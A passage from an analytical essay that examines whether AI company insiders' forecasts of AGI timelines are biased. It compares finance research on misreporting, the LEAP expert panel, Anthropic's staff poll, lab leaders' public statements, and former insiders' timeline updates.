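An AI founder can't easily give up his shares to improve a forecast, and few people could punish him for a bad one, so his position is closer to the students'. Requiring insiders to disclose their holdings is therefore a weaker remedy for strategic misreporting than it looks, at least if readers must decide for themselves how much to discount the forecasts. Announcing a fixed correction for shareholdings wouldn't help, because insiders could adjust their forecasts in advance to offset it.

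### Paying traders to move the price

In a market, traders can profit by correcting a biased price, so the discounting isn't left to readers. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) tested this in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*. Participants traded an asset, and each had some information about its value. In some sessions, the researchers paid part of the group extra for high prices, and the other traders knew this. The manipulators offered more for the asset, but the others adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and the market price was as accurate as in sessions without manipulators.

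*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2013) found that well-funded manipulators whose only interest was moving the price could destroy a laboratory market's ability to combine information, and that they misled people who based forecasts on its prices. For *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi placed random bets in 817 online markets. They could still detect the effect on prices 60 days later, though it had partly faded. Markets with more traders were harder to move.

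A manipulated price recovers only if someone has better information and can afford to trade on it. In the 2006 experiment, the honest traders together had enough information to work out the asset's value, and they collected their profits the same day. Outsiders betting against AGI by 2040 would lack much of the relevant information and might have to wait until 2040 for their money.

### Where AI timelines differ

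Forecasters in these fields were more biased when distortion was harder to detect. Analysts distorted vague recommendations more readily than earnings forecasts, and managers with something to gain exaggerated most when earnings were hard to predict. In Rogers and Stocken's data, forecasts for more distant dates were also more optimistic. By these standards, an insider's private estimate of a benchmark score six months from now deserves far more trust than an onstage remark about AGI.

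In practice, a forecast of "AGI by 2029" is closer to a "buy" rating than to a numerical forecast, because the speaker can decide later what counts as AGI. Company managers have a little of this freedom. Rogers and Stocken cite evidence that some of them issue a forecast and then adjust their reported earnings to match it. Auditors limit how far managers can go, but nobody has that role for a claim like Brockman's that AGI has arrived.

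The size of the bias is much harder to apply to AI timelines. Michaely and Womack had 214 recommendations, and their 18-point gap was still only 2.3 times its standard error. With AGI there will be only one outcome, which is too few to tell lying from hope or bad luck. The forecasts in the studies of analysts, managers and economists could also be checked within a year or two. Extending Rogers and Stocken's finding about forecast distance from a few months to twenty years would be little more than a guess.

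These studies also had better comparison groups. Analysts at other banks could read the same prospectus as the underwriter's analysts, so the difference in their results is some evidence of the stake's effect. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased AI model, so they are a poorer comparison group for AI insiders. The direction of the stake was also clearer in these fields. An underwriter's analyst had a strong reason to praise the shares, while an AI executive can gain from forecasting either early or late dates.

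Transport planners can correct promoters' cost forecasts without knowing why they are wrong. In 2004, Flyvbjerg used data from finished projects to work out how much Britain's Department for Transport should add to promoters' estimates. For rail, the addition was 40% for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to reduce the risk of an overrun to one in five. These figures correct for the combined effects of lying, optimism and selection. An analyst of AI timelines can't calculate an equivalent correction for AGI forecasts because there are no finished AGI projects. She could measure how late insiders' smaller predictions have come true, but a correction based on those might not apply to AGI.

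## What insiders and outsiders say in structured AI surveys

In a survey, people inside and outside the AI companies can answer the same question at about the same time, which makes their answers easier to compare than public statements. Two recent surveys seem to contradict each other, partly because they reached different insiders and compared them with different outsiders. In a panel of 339 experts, people who work in the AI industry forecast about as much progress as academics and policy researchers did. In a poll by the AI company Anthropic, its staff expected much faster progress than the American public did.

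### From conference authors to a paid panel

The best-known early surveys came from AI Impacts, a research group that wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reviews these surveys. AI Impacts asked researchers about milestones such as human-level machine intelligence, sometimes requesting the probability of reaching them within 10, 20 or 50 years. Its payments didn't depend on accuracy. In the survey it published in 2018, the people who replied had spent less time in the field and had lower citation scores than those who didn't, and people with those characteristics expected human-level machine intelligence sooner. This probably biased the results toward earlier dates, for a reason unrelated to anyone's employer.

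Companies and universities both send researchers to these conferences, so AI Impacts could ask insiders and academics identical questions. But sampling from a list of authors leaves out most executives and any engineer who doesn't publish. Changing a question's framing could also shift the answers by as much as the gap an analyst might hope to measure between insiders and outsiders, so she would have to compare only people who had read the same version.

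The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to deal with several of these weaknesses. It invited computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, and policy researchers as experts. It also recruited 60 superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. The organizers plan to survey the same people every month for at least three years.

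Each survey has five or six questions. Before answering, panelists see past data and the rules for settling each question. They give a probability for a yes-or-no event, and write down their reasons for each answer. For a quantity, such as the best AI score by 2030 on a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, they usually give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. These quantiles don't show what a panelist thinks about unlikely outcomes, which a government preparing for a very early arrival of AGI would want to know.

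Experts receive $166.67 per survey. The organizers also award prizes for accuracy, measured with proper scoring rules, and for the best written explanations. They report group results and quote the explanations without names. A panelist therefore has little reason to misstate her forecast on a question that resolves soon.

### Who answered

People in the AI industry were the least likely to take part.

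| How the organizers found them | People in the full sampling frame | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

These rows add up to 280. The other panelists probably came mostly from recommendations, since invitees suggested 172 more people. The organizers then regrouped everyone by current job, so a well-cited computer scientist who had moved to an AI lab counted as industry. The final groups were 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy experts.

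Staff of the top AI labs were 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, so other invitees were about two and a half times as likely to answer. At the median completion time of 44 minutes per survey, the fee came to about $227 an hour, which may not attract someone on a frontier company's salary. Some employers may also discourage staff from taking part, and researchers who have seen unreleased results may worry about revealing them. We don't know whether the missing lab staff would have given earlier or later dates than those who replied.

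Murphy and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, which raised the share of top-lab staff to 16%. They also gave less weight to people with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, who made up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees. Neither the reweighting as a whole nor the adjustment for effective altruists changed the panel's results much.

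That is weaker reassurance than it seems, because the correction assumes that lab staff who answered think like those who didn't. The correction also could not have moved the median far. Even if every lab employee had given a higher forecast than everyone else, doubling their share from 8% to 16% would have moved the panel's median only from the 54th to the 60th percentile of everyone else's answers.

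### Comparing industry staff with other experts

Murphy and colleagues report that differences between the four expert groups were small and rarely significant. They compared the groups on 14 questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Most of these questions asked about several years and quantiles, so they produced 68 forecasts. Testing all six pairs of groups on each forecast gave 408 comparisons, of which 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level.

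Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess of 12 could reflect a few real differences, but it is hard to interpret because the comparisons aren't independent. Someone who gives a high median for 2027 will usually give a high one for 2030 too.

Experts within each of the four groups disagreed a great deal. When the organizers asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. Knowing an expert's group would have helped little in predicting her answer.

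This counts against the claim that anyone who earns a living from AI will forecast faster progress. It is much weaker evidence about insiders, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of the five companies that Murphy and colleagues class as leading: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. Another 21 worked for other prominent AI companies or had contributed to major models. The remaining 35 joined the group in other ways, such as through referrals or a change of job.

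Suppose a typical one of the 20 expected faster progress than 84% of the computer scientists did, while the other 56 industry respondents were no different from the computer scientists. The industry group's average would then be only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the computer scientists'. A test with 76 people on each side would detect that about one time in three. Comparing the 20 directly with the computer scientists would detect the difference more than nine times in ten. The existing data could therefore be used to check fairly reliably for a difference this large, provided that the 20 who agreed to take part are typical of their colleagues.

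The tests also used unweighted data, so reweighting did not affect the comparisons between groups. It did bring the weight of top-lab staff in the panel's overall forecasts closer to their share of invitees.

### Questions the panel will settle itself

The organizers can check forecasts about electricity use against official statistics, but there is no official measure of whether AI progress has been "rapid", so they will resolve some questions using the panel's own later judgment. In the first survey, they described three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, shortens years of research to days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The organizers asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario was the closest to reality.

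In the first write-up, Murphy and colleagues reported the average answer as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. But the panelists had predicted a share of votes, which isn't a probability. If Priya is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", and Omar thinks there is a 25% chance that everyone will choose it and a 75% chance that nobody will, both answer 25%. But only Omar thinks a majority might choose "rapid", and he puts the chance of that at 25%. Readers raised the problem in November 2025, and the blogger titotal published a detailed analysis of it.

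The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. Readers can't infer from that number how likely the experts think rapid progress is.

Questions like this also understate the disagreement between insiders and outsiders, because everyone is predicting the same panel's votes. Suppose all panelists agree that 70% of them would choose "rapid" if AI reached that level and 10% would choose it if AI didn't. An insider who thinks there is a 60% chance of reaching that level would predict a vote of 46%, and an outsider who thinks there is a 10% chance would predict 16%. Their answers would differ by only 30 points even though their beliefs differ by 50. At least two of the 14 questions in the group comparison worked this way, one on these scenarios and one on AI's cognitive limitations.

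### A median of 2050 for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about AGI in LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labor.

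Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%, and superforecasters also gave 80%. Panelists then said when they expected this to happen, if it happened at all. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Combining the two medians therefore gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall probability would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the 80% and the 2050 needn't come from the same person.

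A footnote to the same results defines AGI differently, as a system that outperforms the best human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that was better than 90% of lawyers but worse than the best one might meet the first definition but not the second.

Both definitions require a commercial system, so a company could have AGI internally for some time before it counted. The question also requires a majority of the panel to agree, and skeptics may take a while to be convinced. Insiders' private knowledge would therefore help them less in predicting this date than in predicting the date of the first internal system.

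The Institute reports these results for experts, superforecasters and the public as whole groups, so they don't show whether people at frontier companies gave earlier dates. Staff of the five leading companies made up about 6% of the expert panel in its first three surveys, so even extreme answers from them would barely change the median.

Few of the superforecasters are likely to have a career that depends on AI. If having a stake in AI were the main reason for early dates, we might expect superforecasters to give later dates than the experts, but in this survey they didn't. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

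LEAP also repeated a 2025 question about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where electricity rates 8 and the rise of humans 10. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts. A change in who responded can't explain these increases, and most of these people had presumably seen only public evidence in the meantime.

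Agreement between the two groups doesn't mean they are right. In late 2025 the median expert's forecast for a hard coding benchmark proved too low soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

### Anthropic's poll of its own staff

Anthropic surveyed far more insiders than LEAP did, though all from one company. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

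Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments between August 9 and 12, 2026, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Later that month, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults from an online panel mostly the same questions. When it surveyed the public again in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

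The 91% is a share of people, whereas LEAP's figures are probabilities. Every employee might say they expected such a discovery by 2030, whether they thought it was 55% or 99% likely. "Nobel-level" is also more open to interpretation than LEAP's rules, and the staff may have a less demanding discovery in mind than the public does.

Members of the public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. This difference can't account for the gap. Even if 21% of the public had said "don't know" to the Nobel question and all of them actually expected the discovery, the public's figure would rise only to about 52%.

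The headline figure describes only the staff who answered. People who are excited about AI may be more willing to answer a poll about its future. If only 30% of employees had answered and half of the rest would have agreed, the figure for the whole company would be 62%. Even if everyone who didn't answer disagreed, the company-wide figure would still be above the public's 39% as long as more than 43% of employees had answered.

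Anthropic ran the staff poll, so respondents had to trust their employer with their answers. An employee who thinks progress is about to stall might hesitate to say so, even with a promise of anonymity. But one answer among 1,334 moves the published percentage by less than a tenth of a point, so one employee's exaggeration could do little to raise the share price.

The company had more to gain from the result than any single employee did. It published the study on October 16, 2026. On November 10 it began presenting its planned share offering to investors, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. By the end of that month it was a public company worth $1 trillion, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Investors would probably like to hear that the people building the technology expect so much from it. If only half of the staff had said so, the company could have chosen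 not to publish the poll.

Two of the study's five authors are university economists, Charles Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, though Korinek advises Anthropic on economics. The study also includes less welcome findings. For example, employees who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. Anthropic's stake is therefore a stronger reason to ask what else it has polled its staff about than to doubt the 91%.

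The choice of comparison group probably matters more. American adults aren't AI experts, and LEAP found that experts expected faster progress than the public in 71% of its 68 forecasts. For example, the median expert predicted a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 50%. So some of the gap in Anthropic's study would probably have appeared even if the company had polled professors instead of its own staff. To isolate the effect of working at Anthropic, it would have to ask AI researchers elsewhere the same questions.

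Sacher and colleagues think the staff differ from the public mainly in their experience of what AI can do. The two groups largely agreed about AI's present abilities and saw a similar link between the automation of their own jobs and wider unemployment. But 59% of staff said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees did.

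Someone who supervises several agents all day has evidence that most people lack. But people who find AI unusually useful may be more likely to apply to Anthropic, and enthusiasts may overestimate how much time it saves them. Engineers at other companies who use AI agents just as heavily would be a better comparison. If about 90% of them also expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, heavy use would be enough to explain the gap. If only half did, the rest of the gap would have to come from knowledge of unreleased models, from selection or from motivated belief.

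### Which explanations each survey can test

The AI Impacts surveys can isolate the effect of wording because different researchers answered different versions of a question. They can't isolate any of the four reasons for a gap between insiders and outsiders, so a difference between industry and academic authors could come from any of them. Strategic misreporting is unlikely, though, because each person is one of hundreds or thousands of respondents.

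The same is true of LEAP and Anthropic's poll. Anthropic's staff gave very optimistic answers anyway, so most of them probably believe what they said. An organizer could test this by having an outside firm survey a random half of the staff and promising that the employer would never see their answers. If that half were much less optimistic, some of the others had been giving answers they thought the company wanted.

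Selection is easier to study in a panel that follows the same people for years. If a LEAP economist forecasts AGI for 2045 and then, a year after joining a frontier company, says 2032 while her former colleagues still say 2045, selection can't explain the change. Few panelists will make such a move, but Anthropic hires enough people to collect a larger sample. It could ask new employees for their forecasts before they start and again a year later. Any gap between their first forecasts and those of similar researchers elsewhere would be due mostly to selection.

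A change during the following year could come from better information or from motivated belief, and neither kind of survey can tell which at the time of the forecast. The forecast is sincere in both cases, and either influence can grow the longer someone works at the company. Anthropic could show some outside experts its internal test results under a confidentiality agreement and see how far their forecasts moved toward those of its staff. LEAP's organizers could compare forecasts with outcomes as questions resolve, as some did at the end of 2025, but they would have to score the 20 employees of the leading companies separately from the rest of the industry group. If those employees were more accurate than other panelists, they probably knew more, but if they kept expecting too much progress, motivated belief or selection would be more likely.

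## Public statements by lab leaders compared with elicited forecasts

Few people read surveys of AI experts, and most hear about timelines from the heads of AI companies, in interviews, essays and posts that were not designed as forecasts. Murphy and colleagues collected several such remarks to compare with the results of their expert panel, LEAP. The table adds others from the same period. The speakers are Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Altman of OpenAI; Elon Musk, founder of xAI; and Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind. The latest two entries come from Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Words outside quotation marks are paraphrases.

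| Date | Speaker | Wording | Milestone | Audience | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | Amodei | "could happen in two or three years" | AI that seems like a well-educated person for an hour | Podcast listeners | Dwarkesh Patel's interview |
| Oct 2023 | Legg | 50% chance by 2028 | AGI | Podcast listeners | Dwarkesh Patel's interview |
| Sept 2024 | Altman | "thousands of days" | Superintelligence | Readers of his website | His essay *The Intelligence Age* |
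| Oct 2024 | Amodei | "could come as early as 2026" | "Powerful AI" | Readers of his website | His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| Dec 2024 | Musk | "by the end of 2025" | AI smarter than any single human | His followers on X | Murphy and colleagues |
| Jan 2025 | Amodei | "By 2026 or 2027" | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all things" | World Economic Forum, Davos | Murphy and colleagues |
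| Jan 2025 | Altman | "will probably get developed during" Trump's second term | AGI | Magazine readers | Murphy and colleagues |
| Feb 2025 | Amodei | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" | AI like a country of highly intelligent people | Governments at the Paris AI summit | His written statement |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | By 2027 | AI equal to "Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines" | US Office of Science and Technology Policy | Murphy and colleagues |
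| Aug 2025 | Hassabis | "maybe in the next five to 10 years, possibly the lower end" | AI with all human cognitive capabilities | Newspaper readers | Murphy and colleagues |
| Oct 2025 | Altman | By March 2028, as an internal goal | Automated AI researcher | General public | OpenAI's announcement |
| Oct 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Magazine readers | Kanchwala |
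| Nov 2026 | Legg | Over 50%, provisionally 65%, before 2028 | "Minimal AGI", roughly AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | General public | Digg |

Only Legg gave a numerical probability for the milestone in the table. Musk, in the same post, gave a probability of "~100%" for a different milestone, that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Anthropic's submission is the most formal of these statements, and officials could hold the company to it more easily than to a remark on a stage, but it includes no probability. An early date would also have helped any request for quick government action.

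### Do the dates recede?

Critics often accuse AI executives of always predicting that AGI is two or three years away. One way to test this is to take two forecasts by the same person and divide the change in the predicted date by the time between the forecasts. A result of 0 means the predicted date did not change, and 1 means AGI remained the same number of years away.

Amodei comes closest to fitting the charge. In August 2023 he forecast "two or three years", which has a midpoint of about February 2026. In January 2025 he said "2026 or 2027", which has a midpoint at the turn of 2027, so his date moved later by about 0.6 months for each month that passed. Kanchwala cites another report of his remarks at Davos that month, in which he gave two to three years. By that version, the date moved later by exactly one month per month. But the milestones also changed. An AI that can pass for an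 educated person in an hour's conversation is much easier to build than one that does almost everything better than almost everyone, so the second date should be later.

Repeating an old forecast can also make the predicted date seem later, even though the speaker hasn't changed it. Amodei's forecast of two to three years dates from January 2025, so it meant 2027 or early 2028. A reader who saw the phrase in October 2026, beside Hassabis's new forecast, could easily take it to mean 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala gives the original date, but many people who quote such remarks don't.

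Hassabis used nearly the same definition of AGI in August 2025 and October 2026, but the middle of his range moved from early 2033 to spring 2029, almost four years earlier. Even if he meant only the lower end of his range in 2025, his date moved 16 months earlier. It is less clear how his forecast changed in between, because news outlets disagree about what he said in early 2026, and some reported longer windows from Davos and from a summit in India. He also said that he was "updating nearer and nearer". A forecaster who notices that his estimates keep moving in one direction should ask whether he ought to have moved further already.

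Legg kept his 2028 date but raised his probability, which should have fallen without new evidence. Suppose that in October 2023 AGI had an even chance of arriving before 2028, and that the risk of arrival was the same every month. By late November 2026, with 13 months left and no AGI, the chance would be about 17%. Legg's 65% means that he has seen a great deal of encouraging evidence, or that "Minimal AGI" is an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2023.

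An honest forecaster can repeatedly predict that a breakthrough is the same number of years away. If she thinks there is an even chance of one within two and a half years, and none comes in that time, she may reasonably give the same forecast again. Such a forecast will miss half the time, so a single miss is weak evidence against her. A long run of misses is stronger evidence. Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. If ten such statements had each had an even chance of coming true, all ten would have failed about once in a thousand times.

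### Turning a remark into a distribution

To compare these remarks with survey answers, an analyst has to convert them into probabilities. Legg's 65% is already a probability, but it is only one point on his distribution. It puts his median before 2028, while the other 35% could lie mostly in 2029 or in the 2060s. Altman's "probably" implies a probability above 50% by January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Amodei's Paris statement gives two points, but both are vague, since "possibly" could mean anything from 20% to 60% and "almost certainly" anything from 90% to 98%. Altman's "thousands of days" could mean 2,000, which would end in early 2030, or 9,000, which would end in 2049.

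OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a company goal, not a forecast, so it should stay out of the calculation. Managers may choose a date they expect to miss to hurry their staff, or one they expect to beat to please investors. Altman warned that OpenAI might completely fail to meet this goal.

"Could come as early as 2026" gives an early quantile and no median. Amodei wrote those words in October 2024, about 2.2 years before the end of 2026, and added that powerful AI could also take much longer. The median depends on which quantile "could" stands for and on how spread out his beliefs were. A lognormal distribution suits waiting times, because they can't be negative and may be very long. If σ is the spread, and z is how many standard deviations the chosen quantile lies below the median (on a logarithmic scale), then

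median wait = 2.2 × e^(zσ) years.

The real wait has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 1.65 of the median if σ = 0.5, and within a factor of 2.7 if σ = 1.

| Chance by the end of 2026 | z | Median if σ = 0.5 | Median if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.67 | Late 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 10% | 1.28 | End of 2028 | Late 2032 |
| 5% | 1.64 | Late 2029 | Early 2036 |

An analyst could therefore put Amodei's median in 2027 or 2036 without contradicting anything he wrote. A headline that he "predicts AGI in 2026" would not fit any of these readings.

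Hassabis's "two to three years" looks more precise. The next table shows the probabilities it implies for AGI by the end of 2030, again using lognormal distributions.

| What "two to three years" might mean | Median | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance that AGI arrives within that range | Spring 2029 | Over 99% |
| A 50% chance that it arrives within that range | Spring 2029 | 96% |
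| A median of two and a half years, with σ = 1 | Spring 2029 | 70% |
| The single most likely date, with σ = 1 | Mid-2033 | 32% |

Forecasters do sometimes publish their most likely date, as the last reading assumes. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, did this, and its authors' medians were later, as Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A distribution with a long right tail peaks well before its median. If the interviewer had asked Hassabis for his probability of AGI by the end of 2030, the answer would have ruled out most of the readings in this table.

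### LEAP's comparison with the leaders

Murphy and colleagues summarize the lab leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average LEAP expert gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario by the end of 2030 and a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario in which AI stays close to its 2025 abilities. Murphy and colleagues conclude that experts expect much slower progress than the leaders do.

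They also acknowledge that they can't compare the leaders' claims directly with LEAP's questions. One reason is that the 23% is an expected share of the panel's future votes, while the leaders were talking about the event itself. The milestones also differ. In the rapid scenario, robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world, and driverless cars are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can go off-road. Hassabis's definition covers only cognitive abilities, so an expert could agree with him about AGI by 2029 and still expect the panel to vote for "moderate" because robots were clumsy. LEAP also counts a capability only if it costs no more than a professional's salary and is as reliable as a professional, conditions the leaders didn't set.

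Other differences work in the opposite direction. Panelists will choose whichever of three scenarios is closest, so a world that fell well short of the rapid scenario could still count as rapid. The range of 2026 to 2029 also leaves out Hassabis. In an August 2025 remark that Murphy and colleagues quote, he pointed to 2030 at the earliest.

The comparison on jobs has similar problems. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. LEAP measures this with six occupations, including lawyers and software developers. Amodei had said that AI could raise overall unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. "Could" does not give his median forecast. If he thought this only 20% likely, for example, he and the median expert would disagree much less than it appears from the two numbers.

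Some disagreement remains even after these allowances. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new, workable solutions to hard problems, and human-run labs still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. Someone who expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners by 2027 would give this scenario a very low probability for 2030, not 28%. The experts' written reasons also show the disagreement. One called Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code "a fantastic dud", and another cited Musk's record on self-driving cars. A third argued that radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years. That argument is partly about adoption, which panelists were instructed to leave aside when answering the scenario question.

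The disagreement doesn't show which side is right. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, as Todd reports.

### One company, different settings

Stock analysts sometimes tell the public one thing and fund managers another, so it is worth checking whether AI companies' statements also change with the audience. Within two months, Google DeepMind made two statements that seem to conflict.

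In October 2026 Google published a safety and security report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google found that AI had not significantly sped up the lab's progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. In an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

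Both statements could be true. Suppose the index normally rises by 10 points a year, but each point gets harder to gain, and without AI's help the rise would have slowed to 7. If AI's help keeps it at 10, AI accounts for almost a third of the year's progress, but the lab sees no speed-up. The statements may also be compatible because The News International uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which Google DeepMind's AI was already doing in October. The article paraphrases Kavukcuoglu on this point, so his own wording may have been more careful.

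Each statement also suited its setting. A steady index reassures readers of a safety report, who want to know whether AI development might be getting out of hand. An interview about the fast release of Gemini models is a better place to sound impressive. An analyst who had to choose should give more weight to the October report, because it rests on a trend that the company can measure again and outsiders can ask about.

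Hassabis also gave different audiences different messages that month. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that bad regulation was worse than none. The week before, at a summit in Dublin, he had warned of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards, according to a report that Kanchwala cites. These views are compatible, since someone can want higher standards and still distrust hasty laws. But anyone who heard only one of them would misjudge what he wants from governments.

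Financial projections offer another comparison, because executives have to defend them to investors. In early 2025 Anthropic reportedly projected revenue of up to $34.5 billion for 2027, about a seventh of Microsoft's at the time. Skeptics saw this as a sign that the company didn't believe its own date for AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners. But Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at around $65 billion in September 2026. The cautious figure may have been what Anthropic thought investors would accept, so a forecast isn't necessarily more sincere because it is more conservative or made for investors.

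### Former insiders

Former insiders no longer speak for a company, so their forecasts are a partial check on those of people who do. The best known is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*.

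His group regularly explains why it changes its forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and the group later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027.

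In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of how long it takes for the length of coding tasks AI can complete to double, from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the task length he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Another forecaster can accept the first change, reject the second and work out a new date, but can't do this with Hassabis's "nearer and nearer". In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and the group's dates became only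 slightly earlier.

The November update changed the forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At this milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave the milestone only a 50% chance before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

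Their main reason was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. But METR would not have been surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. In some other calculations, Lifland and colleagues extend trends in what company staff report about their own productivity, and they warn that these reports may be too optimistic.

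A forecaster who leaves a company therefore still depends on it for evidence. The group would have had much less reason to change its dates if it had relied on Google DeepMind's October report instead of METR's estimate for Anthropic.

Legg gave 65% to "Minimal AGI" before 2028. In the same month, Kokotajlo's group gave probabilities as high as 65% to a much harder milestone by the same deadline. This suggests that early forecasts don't come only from people who profit from them, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because former insiders who forecast in public are also a selected group. Someone who left an AI company because progress seemed to be stalling would be unlikely to join a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues also want the industry to pause or slow down, and an early date makes that more urgent.

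### The dispute over sincerity

Alexander describes three explanations critics give for AI leaders' warnings. One is that the warnings are advertising, since an AI clever enough to destroy humanity must be clever enough for office work. Another is that they are meant to distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is that companies want governments to entrust AI to a few large firms and ban everyone else.

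Alexander considers all three clearly false, and his best evidence is the timing of Amodei's statements. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in a recorded debate in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety. Amodei could hardly have invented these fears to sell a product he would not have for years.

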